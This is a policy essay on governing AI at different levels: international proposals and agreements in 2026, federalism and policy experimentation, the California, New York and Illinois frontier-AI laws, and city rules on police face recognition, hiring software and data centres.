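Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. That seems right, and the 20 regulators help show where centralization and fragmentation each fit. Forum shopping is disastrous when a single lenient body can approve a catastrophic project. But when bodies only collect evidence, a second body can find what the first missed, as in local trials of AI tutors.

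### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Several international initiatives appeared in the autumn of 2026, but none of them sets a binding limit on computing power.

Finland and Norway came closest to proposing a monitoring body. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds". It does not give the proposed body power to stop a developer. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the call in September. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

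At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks through shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, 2026). He wanted the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can't bind member states, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

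The Paris Call of 9 November has more detailed promises, and companies signed it as well as governments. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training, but don't say when they would use them. The declaration calls for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but relies on safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This arrangement is closer to the third design than to a central agency.

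The initial list included nine governments and nine companies, again without the United States or China. By the Barbados summit, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth. That is a fair criticism of its legal force, but common ways of testing models and reporting incidents could still make a later agreement easier to verify.

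Britain has a better chance of including the two largest AI powers because both belong to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, sets out what Andy Burnham wants from a "Manchester Compact": human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute will also publish proposed international standards for discussion. The compact is still an aim, with no agreed text.

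The United States and China are also talking directly. In September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI, and that Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

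US export controls on chips are binding and affect computing power far outside the United States. They restrict who gets chips but don't limit the size of an American company's training run. They could help enforce a global limit that China had accepted. But because the United States uses them to stay ahead of China, China has reason to suspect that any proposed limit has the same purpose.

### Which powers should move up

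The case for international action is strongest for measuring and verifying very large training runs. Governments could agree on how to count compute, require developers to declare runs above a threshold, and let inspectors check those declarations against records of chips and electricity. This would burden developers much less than a ban. If the threshold were too low, they would have to do some unnecessary paperwork, but they could still train useful models.

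The case for a global power to stop training runs is also strong, but only for runs that could plausibly cause a catastrophe across borders. The decision to stop a run should depend on evidence about the model's abilities as well as its compute, because efficiency gains will soon make any compute threshold a poor guide. The stop should be temporary unless several independent evaluators confirm the danger, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken or captured agency. A similar power might cover publishing the weights (the internal numbers that let others run a model) of a very dangerous model, because no government can recall them once people in many countries have copies.

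Such an agreement need not begin with all 193 UN members. If only two countries can host the largest training runs, and each has a 5% chance of approving the catastrophic project, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A single regulator for both, with the same 5% chance of approving it, would roughly halve that risk. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore remove much of the risk at first. More countries will have to join as training becomes more efficient, so waiting for universal consent would make the task harder.

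A limit that two powers designed for themselves could also protect their lead. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. These countries would live with the agreement's effects on which models exist and who can build them, so they have a good claim to help set the threshold. Britain's offer to share its institute's expertise would help with testing but would not give them a vote.

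The weakest-link argument does not support global rules for AI tutors, hiring software or police cameras, because one country's mistakes with them do not expose everyone else to catastrophe. It also does not settle who should approve data centres or which government should tax computing power. National governments should also keep the power to refuse a model that international inspectors have approved. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that her government should have, as a condition of the sale, a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier developer's models in an emergency. A small country may need help from larger ones to get a developer to accept that condition, but it can decide for itself when to use the switch.

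## Whether federations learn from policy experiments

Supporters of federalism argue that if states try different policies, all of them can find out what works. The argument for having several institutes test the same AI model is similar.

The best-known version of the idea that states can experiment with policy comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case. In 1925 Oklahoma had declared the manufacture of ice for sale a public business and required a licence for it. Dinan, in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, explains that Ernest Liebmann had no licence and argued that the law arbitrarily restricted his liberty. The Court agreed with Liebmann. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* quotes Brandeis's claim that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

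Brandeis was asking judges to let states experiment, though people now quote him mostly in disputes between states and Congress. Knowledge Problem's *Should Ice-making Be a Regulated Utility?* points out that Oklahoma's experiment also stopped private firms from experimenting. A state that bans AI tutors as an experiment likewise stops its schools from finding out whether the tutors work.

As an argument for leaving powers with states, the laboratory comparison needs four premises:

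1. States try different policies.
2. Somebody measures the results.
3. Other states pay attention to the results.
4. Policies that work spread, and policies that fail stop.

Therefore a federation will find good policies sooner than a country with one central policy.

### Why states may wait for each other

Suppose a trial of some AI policy costs a state $10 million and has an even chance of finding a policy worth $3 million to each of the 50 states. A single state would expect to gain only $1.5 million from the trial, so it won't run it, even though the 50 states together would expect to gain $75 million. Each state would prefer that another state pay, which economists call free-riding.

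The country needs only three trials, however, not 50. If states test different policies, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and one success is enough for every state, a second trial adds $37.5 million of expected value, because it matters only if the first fails. A third adds $18.75 million, and a fourth adds about $9.4 million, which is less than it costs. But no state has a reason to run one of the three trials itself.

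Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) questioned early on whether federalism promotes innovation. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) credits that article with describing the free-rider problem and showing how it discourages politicians who want to stay in office. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) instead reads the article as a model in which politicians' rewards depend on doing better than their neighbours but no politician reacts to what another does.

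Strumpf's own model centres on free-riding. Two regions choose between a policy with known results and an untried one. A central government considers what both regions would learn, but must use the same policy in both. If the regions are similar enough that success in one makes success in the other likely, the central government experiments more than they would on their own. The more regions there are, the less similar they need to be for this to hold.

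The result can change when there are several untried policies. A region then learns more by testing something its neighbour isn't testing, so regions that want to learn from each other may try different policies. This suggests that states or districts may be good at exploring AI tutoring, which has many products and teaching methods to try. They would be worse at answering one expensive question that matters equally to all of them, such as whether outside audits of frontier models find anything.

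Callander and Harstad argue that states may also run the wrong trials. In their model, each of two states chooses a version of a policy, decides whether to test it, and then adopts either its own version or its neighbour's. Suppose one state's ideal strictness for an AI rule is 40 on some scale and the other's is 48. Running a test lowers a state's payoff by 0.3. The test has an even chance of success, and success is worth 1. A rule d points from a state's ideal lowers that state's payoff by 0.0025d².

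The two states would do best jointly by testing rules at 42 and 46, because each could then accept the other's rule if its own failed. When they choose separately, they test at 39 and 49. Each chooses a rule slightly worse for itself so that its neighbour finds copying less attractive and runs its own test instead of waiting.

A central government can improve these incentives if it will later impose one policy on every state. Each state then wants its own policy to be chosen, so it has a reason to run a test and to pick a policy closer to the middle. The drawback is that a state may later have to replace a rule that worked with one it likes less.

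Legislators probably don't often design laws to discourage other states from copying them. The basic model assumes that a state gains nothing when others copy it, but a governor who hopes to be president surely gains from it. The tournament, in which states compete to have their law become the model for a federal one, is more plausible for AI, because companies in the winning state would not have to change their practices a second time.

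### What states copy

*Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) distinguishes three ways a policy can spread. Governments may learn from its results elsewhere, imitate it because it has become respectable, or adopt it to compete, for example for investment. Only learning supports the laboratory argument. Learning is hard to identify, because two states with the same problem may pass the same law without either influencing the other.

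States sometimes copy each other's laws without learning much. Strumpf mentions a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

The best evidence of learning comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which the federal government helps states insure children from poorer families. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied changes to state programmes from 1998 to 2001, checking for every pair of states in each year whether the first changed its policy to resemble the second's. States were more likely to copy a successful programme, which Gilardi summarises as one that raised coverage rates while keeping costs low. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies.

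These were unusually good conditions for learning. The federal government paid much of the bill, and success was easy to count.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, they estimated how a state's chance of adopting the policy depended on which other states already had it. They compared states by how close they were in location, population and economy, presidential voting, and party control of government.

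Until the 1990s, nearness on the map was the best predictor. In the 1970s it had a coefficient of 0.36, against 0.10 for similar voting. By the 2010s the coefficients were 0.42 for nearness, 0.48 for similar voting and 0.64 for control by the same party. For example, if a state under one party's control has a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year, that chance rises to about 9% when the law has spread heavily among states under the same party. It rises to about 7% when the law has instead spread equally heavily among nearby states.

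Similar preferences among voters in states under the same party seem to explain little of the link between party control and policy adoption. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, the coefficient for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that since 1990, when one party gains control of the governorship and both legislative chambers, the yearly chance of passing laws that fit the party's views has risen by about two percentage points, compared with laws that lean the other way. Before 1990, gaining such control had no such effect.

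Most of these results are descriptive, and party loyalty could in principle carry good information. But among policies that economists had evaluated, party had become important for the spread of both effective and ineffective ones. For example, Republican states were the slowest to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, even though the federal government paid at least 90% of the expansion's cost and these states had more people who stood to benefit.

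Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist who studied more than 130 state policies, is more pessimistic. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Is democracy declining in the American states?*, Grumbach reported almost no sign that states copy policies followed by economic success. States did copy policies whose authors then did well in elections, but only from states run by their own party. Grumbach suggested that this is partly because politicians don't want to supply evidence that the other party's ideas work, and partly because each party now has its own network of experts.

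Grumbach's and Volden's findings conflict less than they seem to. Few state laws visibly affect unemployment or total output, as Grumbach partly concedes, so a legislature could learn a good deal from other states without it showing up in these measures. Volden's measure, the share of children with insurance, is much closer to what the law was meant to change. His study also covers the last years before party became the strongest predictor.

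Policy trials are still valuable if states learn only from states run by the same party. In the earlier example, if only 25 states would copy a success, the first trial is worth $37.5 million instead of $75 million, which is still far more than it costs.

The evidence that failed policies stop is weaker. The main database DellaVigna and Kim used doesn't even record repeals, because they are so rare.

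### China's pilots

A central government can run local experiments too, and China has done so on a scale that no federation has matched. Ministries choose "experimentation points", try a policy there, sometimes in several waves, and then decide whether to extend it nationwide. Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020.

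More than 80% of the experiments took place in better-off areas. Nearly half of this bias came from political incentives, such as local officials' hopes of promotion and ministers' personal ties. Local governments also spent almost 5% more than usual on the policy's field during a trial, and this extra spending did not recur when the policy went national.

The choice of pilot sites can distort estimates of a policy's national value. If a policy is worth 6 in rich cities and 1 elsewhere, and a fifth of cities are rich, its national average is 2. A pilot in which four out of five sites are rich would show an average of 5.

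Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully correct for this, though a careful ministry could. It was more likely to extend a policy if the test site was better off, or if the site received an unexpected windfall from land sales during the trial, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national rollout, places that resembled the test sites benefited most.

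China's central government can order or reward policy trials, which solves the free-rider problem, but it measures the results badly. American states don't show the same bias in who goes first. DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that richer or larger states innovate more, although California ranks first.

Central direction may also lead to fewer new ideas. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), a study of millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020, found that tighter central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

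### Three laws for frontier developers

American states passed more AI laws in 2025 (131, by CCIA's count) than in 2024 (107, by New York University's), if both organizations used the same definition of an AI law. But the three laws on frontier developers are very similar.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
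| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main difference | First of the three | New state office that can make rules | Yearly independent audits |

New York's legislature had passed a different bill, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version replaced much of the text, including its definition of covered models, with California's. But New York still gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, as The Paypers notes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules,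 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois took its definitions, thresholds and structure from the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists its additions, including audits, stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation. The ban prevents cities from experimenting as the state has. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

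New York can't have learned from the results of California's law, because Hochul agreed to the changes in December 2025, before that law had taken effect. Her stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a sensible reason to borrow a clearer text, and common wording saves developers money, but she was judging the drafting without evidence that the rules reduce risk. Illinois had six months of California's experience to look at, which is very little for a law about rare catastrophes. Democrats controlled all three state governments, which is consistent with DellaVigna and Kim's findings.

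Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. If so, companies have some of the benefits of uniform rules without Congress having acted, but there is less of the variety between states that the laboratory argument depends on.

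Even if these laws varied more, researchers could not learn from comparing states whether the laws make AI safer. A frontier developer sells the same model everywhere, so a researcher who compared harm from AI in California and Texas would find no difference even if California's law worked perfectly. A state law that changes the model also changes it for every other state, so states cannot experiment without risk to the rest of the country, as Brandeis promised they could.

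State laws on the use of AI are much better suited to comparison because their effects fall mostly within the state. But a law has to be in force before anyone can learn from it, and Colorado rewrote its AI Act before the original duties began.

None of the three frontier laws has a convincing way to measure its results. California's comes closest, because from 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents. But the law sets no baseline and doesn't specify what result would count as failure. A rise in reports could mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that developers had become more honest. Akerman, a law firm, says that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety plans. Illinois's auditors will check this, which is valuable, but a developer's compliance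 with its plan doesn't show that the plan is good.

Officials could still use the small differences between the laws to answer some narrower questions. When a developer reports the same incident to New York first and to California later, officials can compare the two reports and see what the early one missed. The Illinois audits will show whether the plans that California and New York accept without verification were accurate. Both comparisons need time, and if Congress displaced the three laws during 2027, the first Illinois audit would not yet have taken place.

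### Making the differences informative

Staggered start dates would help most with laws on the use of AI. Suppose 20 states agree to require employers to let rejected applicants ask for a human review, and a lottery picks ten states to start two years before the rest. During those two years, the other ten show what would have happened without the rule. The lottery matters because states that volunteer to go first may differ from the others, as China's test sites did.

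Twenty states is a small sample, however. Suppose the outcome is the number of wrongful rejections per 10,000 applicants, and that it would change by different amounts in different states even without the policy, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two groups of ten states would then have a standard error of about 4.5, so a measured difference smaller than 9 could easily be due to chance. A single state could instead assign 1,000 employers by lottery to two groups of 500, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.3, even if employers varied twice as much as states.

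Common incident data would let researchers compare states that never planned a trial. States would need to use the same definition of an incident and measure how much people use the AI system. A state with 30 reports from three million uses has a better record than one with 20 reports from one million, even though it has more reports. A shared reporting form would cost little, and states could adopt it while keeping different rules.

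A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Since repeal is so rare, this is probably the most practical way to end failed policies. The date has to fall after evidence is available. Illinois legislators would have had one round of audits to judge their law by if it had been set to expire at the end of 2028, and three if it had been set to expire at the end of 2030. However, a company that expects a rule to expire may do the minimum and wait.

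Federal grants deal with free-riding directly. In the example of the $10 million trial, a grant of a little over $8.5 million would persuade a state to go ahead, and Congress would need to fund only three such grants. Strumpf describes an alternative in which a region that doesn't experiment has to compensate one that does. If the penalty is set correctly, the threat of it can be enough, and no money changes hands. American states would be unlikely to accept this, so grants seem more realistic.

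The Heritage Foundation published a proposal of this kind for health insurance, by authors who disagreed about the best policy but agreed on testing several. States would choose from a set of federal options, with protections for patients and measurable goals, and their funding would depend on reaching those goals. Tying funding to success is risky. Officials in China put extra money into trials when their careers depended on success, and the results misled the central government. Congress would learn more if it paid states to complete a trial and publish the results, whatever they were.

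It should also pay for trials of the same policy in states run by different parties, because a Republican legislature would find a result from Texas or Utah harder to ignore than the same result from California, New York and Illinois.

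## What cities and counties can decide about AI

Cities were among the first to experiment with regulating AI. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition in 2019, and New York City passed its law on hiring software in 2021, well before any state had a broad AI law. But a state can usually ban local AI regulation, as Illinois did in its law on frontier developers.

### Home rule and Dillon's rule

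American states follow two main approaches to local power. Under Dillon's rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon set out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that its state expressly grants, those that the grant clearly implies, and those it can't function without. Courts deny any power that is in doubt. Under home rule, a state constitution or statute lets a local government act on local matters without asking the state first, as long as it doesn't conflict with state law. Many states combine the two, for instance by giving home rule to large cities but not small ones.

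A city might want to make landlords tell tenants when an algorithm has set their rent. Under Dillon's rule, it can do so only if a state law lets it regulate landlords in this way, while under home rule it can do so unless a state law forbids it.

A state can usually pass a law later that overrides a city's AI rule. Some state constitutions reserve certain local matters for cities, but courts often interpret these protections narrowly when a city's rule affects people elsewhere. Cities also can't invoke the anti-commandeering rule against their states, because it only stops Congress from ordering states to carry out federal policy. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's express permission, and in 2022 the legislature gave that permission, with statewide conditions.

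A local government can run its own agencies, regulate firms within its borders, and decide what people may build there. States have the weakest case for interfering with a city's agencies, because barring the police from using an AI tool, for example, mainly affects the city's residents. An employer that recruits nationally has stronger grounds to object to a city's rule on AI in hiring, and a county's refusal to allow a data centre may affect customers thousands of miles away.

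### Face recognition and city police

San Francisco's ban applies to city departments, which may not use face recognition or information obtained from it. Shops and federal agencies can still use the technology there. Boston's 2020 ordinance also bars officials from having someone else run a search for them, though they may use a match that another agency found on its own initiative.

Portland, Oregon, extended its ban on face recognition to private businesses in 2021. Shops, hotels and other places open to the public may not use it on visitors, with a few exceptions. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is more, so people outside city government have a reason to enforce the rule. The other two bans needed this kind of enforcement, probably more than their sponsors expected.

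Police have got round city bans on facial recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. *These cities bar facial recognition tech*, a 2024 Washington Post investigation, found that San Francisco officers had requested at least five such searches, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had received the results of at least 13. San Francisco's police department admitted that its requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalise the department.

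The New Orleans City Council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. SDM's *New Orleans approves facial recognition after banning the software in 2020* reports that the council voted 4–2 in July 2022, with violent crime at its worst since Hurricane Katrina, to let police use the software in investigations. Police still could not use it as a "surveillance tool".

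Meanwhile, a nonprofit called Project NOLA was sending officers live alerts whenever its cameras spotted someone on its watch list. A former police officer runs its network of more than 5,000 cameras. According to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), over 200 of them could recognise faces. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the 2022 ordinance.

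Kirkpatrick then asked the council to legalize live alerts. In Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, she cites the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail that May, after which Project NOLA's cameras tracked one of them. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that she preferred a city-run system with limits on its use. A council member withdrew the proposed ordinance in August. His mayoral campaign told reporters that the proposal needed more study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

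Officers apparently kept using the network anyway. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) quotes emails from November 2025 in which officers sent photographs to Project NOLA to locate suspects. The police department dismissed a researcher's complaints, saying that this was not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology. The emails are strong evidence for the period they cover, though Stanley concedes that there is no proof of use after November.

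Project NOLA has no contract with the police, so the council can't control it by cancelling one. The council could forbid officers to request or receive matches, and define "use" unambiguously. It could also have someone outside the police department investigate complaints.

There is little evidence on how the bans affected crime. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and links police use of face recognition to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests generally. Neither study tested a ban, and police forces that buy face recognition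 may make other changes at the same time that affect crime and arrests.

New Orleans police rarely used the facial recognition searches that the 2022 ordinance allowed. Politico reported in 2023 that they had run 15 in about ten months. Six produced a match, three of those matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. At that rate, neither banning nor allowing the searches could have visibly affected the city's crime figures. Live alerts might have a larger effect, since they reportedly contributed to dozens of arrests, but nobody has published a comparison with what would have happened without them.

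### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or rank candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

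The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The example below has 100 applicants in each group.

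| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The selection rate is 25% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is the same. Black women's very low selection rate shows up only in the combined categories of race and sex, which the law also requires.

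American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although it might be sued under other laws. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how the law worked in its first months. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers with openings in New York City. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may be different for shops and warehouses.

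These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such software, thinks its use falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

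The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers with bad results have a good reason to withhold them, because publication could help somebody sue.

The fines are too uncertain to change that calculation much. A single violation that lasts all year could in theory cost $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000, the expected fine would exceed that only if the employer had more than a 3.7% chance of getting caught. The chance would have to be higher still if the employer feared a lawsuit.

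Employers who broke New York City's AI hiring law were unlikely to be caught. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local governments, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

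Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP. The department had earlier testified to the city council that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". With calls going astray, the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department did not consistently consult the city's technology office when judging whether the law covered a tool, although it acknowledged that its own expertise was limited.

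The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and predicts that it will scrutinise how companies use algorithms to make decisions. If many more employers start publishing audits, the main problem was probably a shortage of inspectors, but if most still answer that the law doesn't apply to them, it was probably the law's definition of what it covers.

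### Narrow definitions and the limits of a city

Most of the problems with Local Law 144 could have occurred with a state or national law with the same text. A city could fix many of them, for example by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of whether and how it uses hiring software. Failing to file would then be a clear violation, and inspectors would have a list of companies to visit.

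States have chosen different designs. Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026, whereas New York City relies on publicity to discourage biased tools. Connecticut borrowed from New York City's law but will require notices instead of audits from October 2027. Its law will cover any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which should make it harder for employers to claim an exemption.

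Other weaknesses come from regulating at the local level. Most employers rent their hiring software from a company based elsewhere, and that company holds the data an auditor needs. New York City can regulate the employer but has little power over the supplier. A state has more power over the supplier, and the federal government has more than a state. One employer in the survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but kept using them elsewhere, which obeys the law but does not help applicants in other cities.

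The face recognition bans have a similar mix of problems. A state rule could stop police forces from running searches for each other, but a state ban that covered only government agencies would not have hindered Project NOLA. And a better-written ban won't fix a city's failure to punish violations it knows about.

The shortage of inspectors is the strongest argument against relying on cities alone. Even New York City, the largest city in the United States, struggled to review 32 companies properly, and a town of 20,000 people would probably not try. But the state's auditors found the problems without taking over the law's enforcement, which suggests a state can improve local enforcement by auditing it.

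In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki each opened a public register of the city's own algorithms, the systems they control most directly. A typical entry describes what a system does, what data it uses, how staff supervise it and whom residents can contact. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. However, a state audit in 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out earlier recommendations on AI governance, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

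Like Local Law 144, a register doesn't show residents which systems are missing. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, pointed out that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered only a limited number of systems, and warned that they could become "ethics theater". This problem is easier to solve for a city's own agencies than for private employers. A council could refuse to pay for any software that is not on the register, and its finance office could check the invoices. Those checks would miss free tools and programs that staff write themselves. They would also have missed Project NOLA's alerts, which the police did not pay for under any contract.

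### Data centres and control over land

Local zoning rules determine what owners may build on each piece of land. If the rules for a site don't allow a data centre, the developer needs the city or county to change them or grant an exception. A local government can also declare a moratorium, a temporary halt on new applications or approvals. According to *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an online inventory, most moratoriums last 6 to 12 months and are meant to give officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules.

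Several of the 2026 moratoria were shorter. Pima County, Arizona, narrowly approved one of 120 days in September (Cree 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days. In November San Mateo County, on the edge of Silicon Valley, approved a 45-day moratorium that covered only land outside its cities (Maripuu 2026, *San Mateo County supervisors approve temporary data center moratorium*), so a developer could still apply to one of the cities. Durham County, North Carolina, avoided such a gap by matching the city of Durham's pause, which runs until May 2027 (Michaels and Chen 2026, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*).

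Counts of the communities that have paused or banned data centers differ widely. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes outright bans in its total. A July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, cited by S&P Global, found only 54 local moratoria. A few months of growth would not easily explain so large a gap, so the two counts probably used different definitions or sources. Even 500 is little more than 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States.

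So far the moratoria have hardly reduced national computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found likely delays to three, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts (about 11%) planned in areas with moratoria. The count leaves out a separate state pause in Texas. Many moratoria came too late to affect a project or did not cover its site or the permit it needed. Tilton (2026) points out in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are also concentrated in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going to rural ones.

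Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Projects can be blocked or delayed without a moratorium if residents sue, a board refuses to rezone a site, or a developer gives up before the vote. The figure is therefore a better guide to local power than the number of moratoria, but it overstates the loss of capacity if developers build the same projects elsewhere.

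Developers refused by one county can often build a data centre in another, because they need only one county to agree. If 20 counties had suitable sites and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept is about 99%. A county can therefore refuse a data centre without doing much harm to the country's supply of computing power. The same arithmetic makes local control unsafe when a dangerous AI project can apply to 20 national regulators and needs approval from only one.

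Local refusals of data centres are linked, because opposition groups can learn from each other. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). States can also stop many sites at once. New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and Texas has halted new grid connections for them until an audit is complete, as McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) describes. Bills in Georgia and Michigan would stop local governments from approving data centres even where residents want them. Both were still awaiting a vote in June, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

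Cities and counties can approve too many data centres or too few, because the harms and benefits fall on different people. Neighbours live with the noise and share their water supply, while most of the AI company's customers and shareholders live elsewhere. A county that considers only its own residents may therefore refuse too often. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres.

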